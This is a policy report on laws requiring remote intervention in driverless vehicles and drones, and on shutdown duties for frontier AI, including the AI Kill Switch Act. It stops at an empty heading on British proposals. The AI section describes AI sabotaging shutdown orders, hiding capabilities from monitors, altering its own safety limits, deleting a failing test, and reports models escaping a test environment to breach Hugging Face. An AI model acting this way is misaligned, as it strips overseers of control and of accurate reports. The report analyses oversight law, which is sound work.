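# Remote Intervention as a Condition for Operating Driverless Vehicles, Drones and Frontier AI

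## Why permission to operate can depend on remote intervention

An intervention condition is a legal requirement that a machine's operator keep the ability to intervene remotely. A regulator may impose it as a condition of permission, which an applicant must meet before the machine runs, or as a standing duty for as long as the machine runs. The most familiar cases are driverless cars and trucks, followed by drones flown beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning out of the operator's direct view. Lawmakers have also proposed that developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, keep the ability to shut those models down.

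Road and aviation law developed on the assumption that a person would be at the controls. Besides steering, a driver notices that the road ahead has flooded, pulls over for a police officer, and backs out of a street where firefighters are laying hose. Without a driver on board, these situations have to be handled by the machine itself or by a person elsewhere, and most lawmakers require some of both.

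The machine's own response is usually to stop. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The German definition, in the 2021 wording from the Bundestag, the German parliament, is stricter because it requires the vehicle to stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights, either on its own or when prompted by its remote supervisor.

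A driverless vehicle that has stopped safely may still block a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes how the state came to address this problem. California's 2018 rules required a communication link that reported a vehicle's location and status and let remote staff talk to passengers. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority complained to the state's Public Utilities Commission about driverless vehicles that had halted in travel lanes, some for minutes and some for hours. In 2024, after public safety officials in San Francisco raised concerns, the legislature passed AB 1777, which added requirements that a remote human operator be able to immobilize the vehicle and that emergency officials be able to move it or have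 it moved.

Texas requires much less of the remote person. *S.B. No. 2807*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, requires a commercial driverless vehicle to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition when its driving system fails. The operator must also give the state a plan explaining how emergency services can contact a "fleet support specialist" while the vehicle is operating. The act's provisions on automated vehicles do not require that this specialist be able to stop or move the vehicle. It is doubtful that a duty to be reachable counts as an intervention condition.

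### Routine help and emergency intervention

Vehicle rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant advises a driverless vehicle or gives it new goals but does not steer or brake it. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. A service that relies on remote driving from start to finish falls outside the intervention condition, because somebody is driving throughout. Germany has a separate ordinance for such services, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes them as a driving mode distinct from autonomous driving.

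Some driverless vehicles need remote help to complete ordinary trips. For example, a vehicle in Germany might meet a parked lorry that it could pass only by crossing a solid line. Under Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which Fischer (2025) quotes in a presentation on the German approval rules, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and then propose possible manoeuvres to the Technical Supervisor, as German law calls the responsible remote person. The Technical Supervisor must also monitor the vehicle and deactivate it if difficulties arise, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

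The distinction between routine help and emergency intervention matters to a regulator because problems with routine help show up in ordinary business. If there are too few remote assistants or their screens are inadequate, vehicles sit still, customers complain and the operator loses money within days. An emergency power may go unused for months, and ordinary business gives nobody a reason to test it. A good record in routine help is also weak evidence of how well an operator will handle emergencies, when many machines may need attention at once and the remote person may have to overrule a machine that has sent no request for help.

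Drone rules tend to give remote staff an emergency role. A delivery drone typically flies a programmed route without step-by-step guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed that operators of higher-risk flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) employ "flight coordinators". According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, they would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Unlike a car, a drone cannot stop where it is for long, so its operator needs procedures for a lost link, when the connection between the machine and its remote staff has failed.

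### Five questions about any requirement

A rule that "a remote operator must be able to intervene" leaves most of its requirements unspecified, and understanding them means answering five questions.

1. What can the remote person command? The possibilities run from answering a telephone, through approving a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, to stopping the vehicle or steering it. In California both remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there.

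2. Over what link does the command travel? A California manufacturer must certify that it monitors the link continuously and uses a redundant network to do so. It must also describe what protects the vehicle if the link degrades or fails.

3. Who gives the command? This covers the number of staff, their training, their hours and their location, and also whether they can understand the scene in front of the machine. The DMV has confirmed to the Assembly committee that a foreign driver's licence is valid for the purpose, so California's remote staff may work outside the United States.

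4. How fast must it happen? The answer depends on when the clock starts and stops. California manufacturers must answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds, and must direct their fleets away from a closed area within two minutes of receiving a message about it. Neither figure limits the time until a particular vehicle moves.

5. How does the operator prove it? Texas accepts the applicant's written statements. California also asks for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the link and the emergency telephone line, however, it relies on self-certification, the applicant's own formal statement that it meets the requirement.

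Strength in one part of a remote intervention system cannot make up for weakness in another. A remote driver with a steering wheel and ten years of experience cannot help if the connection is dead. An excellent connection does little if the vehicle needs someone to drive it and the remote operator is only allowed to give advice.

### When a capacity exists only on paper

An operator has a real capacity to intervene if a person on duty can learn of a problem, understand it, and send a command that reaches the machine in time to change what happens. The capacity is nominal if the operator meets the written requirement but one of those steps would fail, for example because nobody is beside the stop button or because a well-staffed control room's command would arrive after the collision.

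An operator's capacity to intervene remotely can be nominal even if the operator has deceived no one. For example, a firm might run 200 driverless delivery vans at night. Its application states that remote staff can stop and redirect any van, that the firm has tested this, and that two trained people are always on duty. One night a river floods part of the city and 60 vans halt in the streets. Each van takes one person three minutes to redirect, so the two staff need an hour and a half to clear them all, and one of the last vans is blocking an ambulance route. Every statement in the application was true, but the firm had tested the function on only one van at a time.

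Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have taxis cleared from the streets, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes on one call, according to the California State Assembly paper. The mayor ended up contacting Waymo's chief executive personally. The taxis eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, so Waymo had not lost its fleet, but its capacity to respond fell well short of what the city needed that night. An inspector who called on a quiet afternoon might not have noticed the problem.

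A flood or a power cut can also weaken the mobile network, fill the call queue and confuse the vehicles within the same hour. This matters when a regulator assesses an applicant whose link works 99% of the time and whose staff respond promptly to 99% of calls. Multiplying the two figures suggests that both will hold about 98% of the time, but only if the failures are independent. During a flood or a power cut, when emergency services need help, the joint figure may be far lower.

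### The vehicle and drone regimes in December 2026

Permissions differ in what they cover as well as in how strict they are. Some regulators approve a vehicle, some approve a company, and some approve a place or a type of flight. Several combine these.

| Regime | Permission it grants | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permits for testing with a driver, for testing without one, and for deployment | New rules adopted 28 April 2026; some duties phased in later |
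| Texas | Authorization for commercial driverless transport of goods or passengers | Statute effective 1 September 2025; enforceable since 28 May 2026 |
| Germany | Vehicle operating permit, approved operating area, and registration | In force under an act of 2021 and an ordinance of 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Vehicle authorisation and operator licence; separate permits for passenger services | Automated Vehicles Act passed May 2024; government target for the full scheme is the second half of 2027 |
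| Japan | Permission from a prefectural public safety commission for driverless operation | In force since 1 April 2023 |
| China | City permits for testing and service, alongside a national pilot programme | National trial guidelines of 2023; city regulations, including Shenzhen's (2022) and Beijing's (2025) |
| US drones, Part 107 | Waiver of the rule that the pilot must keep the drone in sight | In force since 2016 |
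| US drones, proposed Part 108 | Permit for lower-risk BVLOS flights, certificate for higher-risk ones | Proposed 7 August 2025; final rule unpublished as of 3 December 2026 |
| EU drones, specific category | Authorisation after a risk assessment, or a declaration for standard scenarios | In application since 31 December 2020 |
| Canadian drones | Pilot and operator certificates for lower-risk BVLOS; case-by-case approval for other BVLOS flights | BVLOS rules in force since 4 November 2025 |

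In California, a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for deployment, which California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as operation on public roads outside a testing programme. The same requirements for remote staff apply at the deployment stage. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules, with some provisions taking effect immediately and others later. Since 1 July 2026, about six months after the San Francisco blackout, applicants have had to certify the 30-second emergency line for vehicles under 10,001 pounds. In June, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver and six held permits to test without one.

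The Texas authorization is free and does not expire. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists six requirements for vehicles. An applicant acknowledges in writing that its vehicles meet them and certifies that the state's public safety department has the plan for emergency services. The motor vehicle department must approve any application that complies. It announced the start of enforcement on 2 June in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) and opened a public complaint process at the same time.

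In Germany, an autonomous vehicle needs three decisions before it can operate, according to slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, a state authority or the federal motorway company approves the operating area, and the vehicle is then registered. The 2022 ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon reprints, places duties on the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and the Technical Supervisor. Some of these rules may change under a bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, on which a parliamentary committee held a hearing on 23 February 2026. In its statement for the hearing, the KBA (2026) supported harmonising the German definitions with international ones.

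The remaining vehicle regimes also provide for people to oversee vehicles remotely, though they use different names for the role. The British act provides for licensed "no-user-in-charge operators", companies responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody aboard is in charge. In Japan, a permit holder must appoint a supervisor for its driverless vehicles. China's national guidelines allow fully driverless taxis to operate in designated areas with remote safety staff, if the city government agrees.

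In the US, Part 107 covers small drones of up to 55 pounds (Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*), and an operator who wants to fly one out of sight needs a waiver. AUVSI, the trade association for uncrewed vehicles, describes the resulting system as a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has limited the growth of such flights (*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*). The proposed Part 108 would create a regular route to permission for these flights. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 (*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, 2025) and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Its contents were not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

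The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The August 2025 proposal is therefore the only public text, and any comparison with Part 108 has to use it, although the final rule may differ. The most likely changes are to rights of way and the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible to one another, because the FAA reopened public comment on those subjects in January 2026, but not on the provisions for flight coordinators.

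## What remote staff must be able to do to a vehicle or drone

Remote staff can intervene in six ways, from weakest to strongest: answer a machine's request for help, give it a new goal, order it to stop, move it a short distance, drive or fly it in real time, and, with a drone, end the flight. A stronger intervention takes more control from the software but is not always more useful. For example, an order to stop does nothing for a driverless taxi that has already halted across a fire hose, but a new goal around the corner may solve the problem.

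The table shows how four regimes treat each command. "Left open" means the rules neither require nor forbid the command. Texas does not appear because its statute requires none of the six commands, only that the operator's specialist be reachable.

| Command | California | Germany | US drones, proposed Part 108 | EU drones, specific category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a request for help | Permitted | Required | Left open | Left open |
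| Set a new goal | Required of remote assistants | Permitted, as a manoeuvre that the vehicle carries out itself | Left open | Required of remote pilots |
| Order a stop | Required | Required | Left open | Required, as a duty to discontinue a dangerous flight |
| Move it a short way | Required, unless an official on the spot can move it | Through the vehicle's own software, or by direct control from within 6 metres | Not applicable | Not applicable |
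| Drive or fly it | Permitted, with a permit for each remote driver | Only under a separate ordinance | Left open | Permitted |
| End the flight | Not applicable | Not applicable | Left open | Required in the standard scenario for BVLOS flights |

### Answering requests and setting new goals

German law regulates requests for help in the most detail. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, last amended in May 2026) provides for two procedures. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene to help the Technical Supervisor decide whether to authorise it. If the software cannot handle the situation for another reason, the manufacturer may let the supervisor specify the manoeuvre. In both cases, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

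The supervisor must release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle requests it, but only if the supervisor can assess the manoeuvre from the data and it would not endanger traffic. If a camera image is too poor to show whether the opposite lane is clear, the supervisor does not have to release the manoeuvre, and the vehicle stays where it is.

The duty to monitor the vehicle described in the CMS guide should be read narrowly. Section 1e requires a vehicle that can drive without permanent monitoring, and the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) says the supervisor is not a substitute for a driver and is not obliged to watch constantly. The supervisor needs equipment that raises an alert when a decision is due, so the arrangement depends on the vehicle recognising that it needs help.

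Waymo described a similar practice in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Ed Markey, according to *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report published by Interaksyon. The driving system contacts remote assistants when it meets an ambiguous situation, and it usually resolves the issue itself. The assistants do not watch vehicles for trouble.

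California does not require vehicles to request help. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets a remote assistant advise a vehicle, revise its goals, and alert its software that the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition. A new goal can also go to a whole fleet at once, such as when an emergency official closes an area.

California limits where remote staff may send heavy driverless trucks. The state barred driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from public roads until it adopted new rules in April 2026, as Trucking Dive reported. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires these trucks to keep to specified routes. When conditions force a detour, the remote assistant or remote driver must follow the directions of first responders and traffic control staff. Remote staff may not choose the new route solely with a commercial map program that ignores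 the legal limits for that type of truck. They may use an alternate route only if the truck has to keep moving for safety, not to complete a delivery.

### Stopping a vehicle

Sections 227.38 and 227.40 of the California testing rules list what remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to do, in almost the same words. Section 228.06 of the deployment rules applies both lists to vehicles in regular service. Anyone in either role must be able to:

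- immobilise the vehicle;
- follow instructions from first responders;
- let an emergency official move the vehicle, if it has an override system, or make it move as the official directs; and
- bring it to a controlled stop in its current travel path, where it stays stopped and performs no autonomous functions.

The regulation leaves some doubt about how much of this is compulsory. It joins the first three items with "or", so read literally, any one of them would be enough. The more natural reading is that remote staff must be able both to immobilise the vehicle and to get it moved by one of the two methods. This also fits the California State Assembly's account of AB 1777, the 2024 law behind the requirement.

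The two sections apply only to people who act as remote drivers or remote assistants, which could leave out a manufacturer that has neither. A requirement in force since 1 July 2026 closes most of that gap for vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The manufacturer must certify that it has remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or move it as an official directs, with the options again joined by "or". The requirement does not cover heavier trucks, but their manufacturers must staff an emergency telephone line and certify that remote staff can comply with officers during an inspection.

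California's rules contain two stop commands. With the first, a remote assistant alerts the software that a minimal risk condition is needed, and the vehicle determines how to stop and may pull over first. The second is a controlled stop in the current travel path, which keeps the vehicle in its lane and inactive. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why the difference matters. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The right command was to stay in place, although a remote person would have had only moments to give it.

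Germany has a single stop command, which the act calls deactivation. The Technical Supervisor and the passengers must all be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. The vehicle must respond by bringing itself to a minimal risk condition in as safe a place as possible, rather than by cutting the power or simply applying the brakes.

The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), a short English summary of the legislation, describes a supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle or enable manoeuvres from outside. This describes the supervisor's powers accurately, but the duties are narrower. Section 1f requires the supervisor to deactivate the vehicle without delay once the vehicle signals the need. It contains no equally explicit duty to deactivate a vehicle that is driving dangerously but has sent no signal. A supervisor who noticed the danger could still act, but no one is required to watch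 for it.

Permission to operate nonetheless depends on the power to deactivate the vehicle. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) requires the vehicle's keeper to show that deactivation is possible at all times in the operating area. The authority must revoke its approval of the area if this is no longer assured.

Japan's Road Traffic Act requires a remote supervisor to watch the monitoring equipment and to end automated operation immediately if the equipment is not working properly. The duty to stop therefore applies when supervision fails as well as when the vehicle fails. The British Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, leaves the detailed requirements for licensed operators to regulations. Under the act's wording alone, an operator might respond to a problem by stopping the vehicle remotely or by sending a mechanic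 to it.

### Moving a stopped vehicle

In California, a remote assistant must be able to move a vehicle as an emergency official directs, but by definition does not steer, brake or accelerate it. The assistant must therefore give the vehicle a goal, such as a parking space 30 metres ahead, and rely on the software to drive there. If hoses cover the road and the software finds no acceptable path, the vehicle stays where it is, even though the assistant has the ability the regulation requires.

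Officials at the scene may be able to intervene instead of remote staff. California does not require an override system, but a vehicle under 10,001 pounds that has one must allow police officers and firefighters to immobilise or move it in an emergency, and the manufacturer must train them to use it. Every manufacturer of driverless vehicles must also publish a plan explaining to first responders how to get a vehicle out of the traffic lanes, alone or with help from remote staff, and what to consider before towing it. For a vehicle with no override system, the only options are a working remote command, a remote driver or a tow truck.

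Members of Waymo's Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and safety incidents, can also prompt a stopped taxi to move forward a short distance at 2 miles an hour to leave the travel lane, according to Interaksyon. It is unclear whether California would class this as remote driving. It fits the state's definition if the person controls the acceleration in real time, but it looks more like remote assistance if the software controls the movement after the prompt.

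Waymo told Senator Markey that it had never used the function outside training. This means that Waymo did not use it during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when the city badly needed taxis moved. There may have been good reasons, such as blocked junctions or too few trained staff, but a regulator should still be cautious about counting the function as a working capacity.

Under German law, the Technical Supervisor must find out what triggered a minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary, and must document the result, before ending it. A vehicle without conventional controls cannot leave this stopped state until the supervisor acts. If a defect caused the stop, someone has to drive the vehicle manually until the defect is repaired.

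Manual driving in this sense requires a driver in or near the vehicle. The ordinance allows a person outside the vehicle to control it only at walking pace and from no more than 6 metres away in a straight line. At higher speeds the driver must sit in the vehicle. If a defective shuttle stops in a tunnel, the person in the control room can talk to the passengers and switch off the autonomous function, but cannot drive the shuttle out.

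The ordinance makes an exception for a stopped vehicle that endangers or obstructs traffic. The vehicle must leave the road without delay, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the stored data. Clearing the road first is sensible, but if a defect caused the stop, only someone who travels to the vehicle can meet this duty, so compliance depends on how far away that person is.

### Driving a vehicle from a distance

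None of the regimes in the table requires a driverless vehicle to have a remote driver. California permits remote driving, but a manufacturer that uses it must tell the state which driving tasks it may assign to remote drivers and in what circumstances, and each remote driver needs a permit. The remote driver may do all or part of the driving, including shifting gears, and may take over when the automated system fails.

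Remote driving's main advantage is that the vehicle can move even when its software finds no acceptable path. A person who sees that the only obstacle is a flattened cardboard box can drive over it. But the vehicle's movement then depends on the person's judgement and the connection, both of which may be at their worst in the conditions the software couldn't handle. With remote assistance, the vehicle still uses its own sensors and brakes to avoid collisions. Operators may reasonably prefer this, and Waymo told Senator Markey that it has not used remote driving.

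Germany's separate ordinance on remote driving has been in force since December 2025. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's commentary on the ordinance, points out that the rules treat a remote driver as an ordinary driver without fully adapting the duties. A remote driver must still put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure the load and wait at the scene of an accident. The Technical Supervisor does not face this problem in the same form, because the Road Traffic Act created that role with its own list of duties.

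### Commands to drones

Under EU aviation law, the remote pilot of a drone flying automatically is the person who monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time. In the specific category, which covers most BVLOS flights, the remote pilot must avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and must end the flight if continuing could endanger other aircraft, people, animals, property or the environment. Remote assistants for driverless taxis have no comparable duty to watch each trip and decide whether it should continue.

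The same EU rules also define "autonomous operations" as operations during which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. An operator in the specific category can seek authorisation for such flights, provided it allocates the pilot's responsibilities properly among its staff. The EU requirement therefore applies only to flights that have a remote pilot, and an operator may be able to satisfy the authority that a particular flight does not need one.

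In the United States, the Part 107 rules require the remote pilot in command to be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the regulations. For higher-risk flights, the proposed Part 108 would replace the remote pilot with flight coordinators and an operations supervisor, who would have overall responsibility for safety and security. Neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate.

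The requirement to intervene when necessary does not specify which commands the coordinator must have. A coordinator who can make a drone hold its position, return or land might satisfy it, and so might one who can only order a return. Onboard equipment would handle much of the collision avoidance, since drones would have to detect and avoid other cooperating aircraft automatically and yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position.

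Ending the flight means forcing the drone down wherever it is. This is the strongest command because it usually damages or destroys the drone. The EU standard scenario for BVLOS flights allows operators who have made a declaration to fly over a controlled area of sparsely populated ground. They must use a class of drone that gives the remote pilot a way to end the flight. This mechanism must be independent of the automatic flight control system, force the drone to descend and prevent it from flying on under power.

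### Who has the last word

Driverless vehicles can sometimes reject input from remote staff. Waymo says, according to Interaksyon, that its taxis can reject a remote assistant's suggestion and that the onboard system remains "the primary, real-time authority for safe operation". German law requires a vehicle to check any manoeuvre that the Technical Supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must instead bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

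A good argument for this arrangement is that the vehicle has current data from all its sensors, while the remote assistant sees a selection of images that arrive slightly late. A cyclist may have entered the gap since the assistant approved the manoeuvre. But the software reviewing the assistant's suggestion may be the same software that misjudged the scene. If it has mistaken steam from a manhole for a wall, the assistant can identify the steam correctly and still be unable to get the vehicle through it.

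A vehicle that wrongly rejects an instruction to go stays where it is, which is often a nuisance and sometimes a serious obstruction. Wrongly rejecting an order to stop is more dangerous, because the vehicle keeps moving while a person who has seen a danger can do nothing about it. This is the best reason for treating a stop order differently from a suggestion.

The law in both Germany and California appears to require a vehicle to obey a remote order to stop. The German provision on deactivation contains no safety check like the one for manoeuvres, so the vehicle may choose where to stop but must still stop. California requires that remote staff be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop, which they could not do if the vehicle could refuse the order. Waymo's public account concerns suggestions and does not settle how its taxis treat a stop order. It also dates from about two months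 before California adopted the current rules.

A binding stop order may still fail if it has to pass through the driving software. In California, a remote assistant sends an instruction and the vehicle's systems do the braking. Section 227.40 does not require a separate channel to the brakes. The order should work if the software is functioning but has made a poor decision. It might not work if the software has frozen or is misreading its inputs, which is when a stop could be most urgent. The independent mechanism required in the EU drone scenario avoids this weakness. A regulator assessing a road vehicle could ask the manufacturer to demonstrate a remote stop with the main driving software disabled.

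People may also disagree about what the vehicle should do. In California, remote staff must obey the police officer during a traffic stop or vehicle inspection and must not move the vehicle unless the officer directs them to. In Germany, a passenger can deactivate the vehicle without the supervisor's agreement, which helps if the passenger has seen smoke but also allows someone to halt a bus as a prank. The German act assigns the supervisor's powers to a natural person. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association, proposes that a company should also be able to hold the role, with operational tasks clearly assigned among its staff. This change would make it more important to establish in advance whose order counts when two people on the same shift disagree.

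### Places where stopping is dangerous

Ordering a vehicle to stop is safe only if it can safely remain where it stops. Suppose a driverless car stops in a motorway lane, and a driver following a lorry first sees the car from 100 metres away, when the lorry swerves. At 120 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 50 metres before braking. Even with hard braking over the remaining 50 metres, the driver would hit the stationary car at about 70 km/h.

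On a motorway, then, the German form of stop is usually preferable because the vehicle first tries to reach a safer place. However, once a German vehicle has slowed down after a defect, it may travel only at walking pace with its hazard lights on, so a vehicle in the outside lane might have to creep across faster traffic to reach the hard shoulder. California requires manufacturers to describe how a vehicle whose driving system fails will move away from active lanes, as far as practicable, but the controlled stop that remote staff must be able to order has no such qualification.

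Timing is critical at rail crossings because a train cannot steer around a car and may need several hundred metres to stop. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 8 metres in a second. If a remote assistant orders an immediate stop when the screen shows the car just short of the tracks, and the brakes respond a second later, the car may stop on the tracks. The correct command at that point is to keep going and stop on the far side.

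An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop as a car can. A drone with several rotors can hover for as long as its battery lasts, but one that relies on fixed wings for lift has to keep moving. Ending the flight brings the aircraft down onto whatever is below it. The FAA proposal would allow aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, to fly at heights of up to 400 feet. Ignoring air resistance, an aircraft of that weight falling from that height would hit the ground with about as much energy as a 1,500 kg car travelling at 110 km/h. If a damaged drone is over a housing estate and can still reach an empty field, the flight coordinator would normally do better to send it there than to end the flight immediately.

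Remote staff need at least two kinds of stop, one that stops the machine where it is and one that lets it continue to a safer place first. They also need to know which one each button triggers. A regulator can test this by asking the operator to show what happens when a stop command reaches a vehicle on a level crossing or a drone above a busy road.

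## What shutting down a frontier AI model would require

Shutting down a frontier AI model means stopping inference, the running of the trained model to produce outputs, on every copy that matters. One working command will stop a driverless taxi, which is in one place, but companies run many copies of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) at once on servers in different data centres. Lawmakers who want developers to keep the ability to shut a model down have had to decide which copies count and who may give the order.

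California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly and a written protocol describing when it would do so. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer's training or inference.

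Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main complaint was that it selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed current proposal is a bill in the US House of Representatives from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Congress's official record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. The provisions described here come from the draft text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds, reporting deadline and fines for the introduced bill.

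In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that meets three tests:

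- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar; and
- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

These tests miss some important cases. A very capable model used only inside the company that built it has no outside customers, so it would not bring the company under the bill. A newcomer whose first model earns $2 billion in its first year would have no shutdown duty until the following January. But revenue from an older model would make an established developer a covered company, and its duties would then probably extend to its new model too.

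The tests may also cover companies that don't develop AI models. A cloud provider that hosts another firm's model and earns $500 million from it appears to meet all three tests. The sponsors describe the bill as applying to developers, so they may not have intended to cover hosts, but doing so would help with one of the harder parts of a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could use those updates to clarify whether hosts are covered.

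Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to:

1. stop inference;
2. terminate users' access;
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as posing a risk; and
4. shut the system down.

The draft does not define the fourth ability, so what it adds to the first two is unclear. It could mean ending training, or halting programs that an AI agent has already started on other computers. Neither the list nor the definitions mention training, which SB 1047 covered explicitly. A company could have the first three abilities and still continue to train the model that caused the trouble.

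The draft also tells the Secretary to consider requiring a framework of graduated measures. Under it, a company could slow inference, limit access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the act as establishing this framework, but the Secretary could comply by considering it and then requiring nothing beyond the four basic abilities.

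### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
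- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category is much wider than the second. The draft gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without authorisation, but the examples do not limit the definition and no minimum harm applies. Read literally, the definition would cover a programming agent that is asked to fix a fault and deletes the test that revealed it, because the agent has pursued an unintended goal. The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a shutdown would be hard to defend in this case, though a lesser order might be defensible.

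A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify this. Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators need the evidence, but it also means that someone could restart the model after the shutdown, so the company has to guard them.

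The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company that uses its full 48 hours may wait a week in total. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no maximum duration for an order and no test for lifting it.

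The maximum fine is $2 million a day for breaching the section and $20 million a day for breaching the part on emergency orders. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, which is less than either maximum. But a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so it would lose more by obeying a full shutdown order than by paying the maximum fine. The Attorney General could still ask a court to compel the company to obey, which is probably the more serious threat.

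The draft excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report or a broken web form, but it would also seem to excuse a company whose shutdown function failed during a real emergency, as long as the company repaired it within a month. If companies have a duty to keep the shutdown function working, its failures need a stricter rule.

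### The two incidents behind the bill

The sponsors argue that the bill addresses two recent events. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline because the government considered their guardrails inadequate. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

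The bill fits neither event well. It covers only incidents that occur outside "structured testing", and as Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the testing exemption ended when the models left the test environment, but the Secretary would be relying on a contested reading during an emergency. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the draft predates both Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI's acknowledgement on 21 July, which may explain the poor fit.

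In the June case, by contrast, the government feared what the Anthropic models might make possible, but the bill's emergency power applies only after an incident has happened. An order to take a model offline as a precaution therefore appears to be outside that power. The Secretary could still use the rules to require graduated measures where there is a credible risk, and might be able to identify particular users for suspension.

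### British proposals for emergency shutdown

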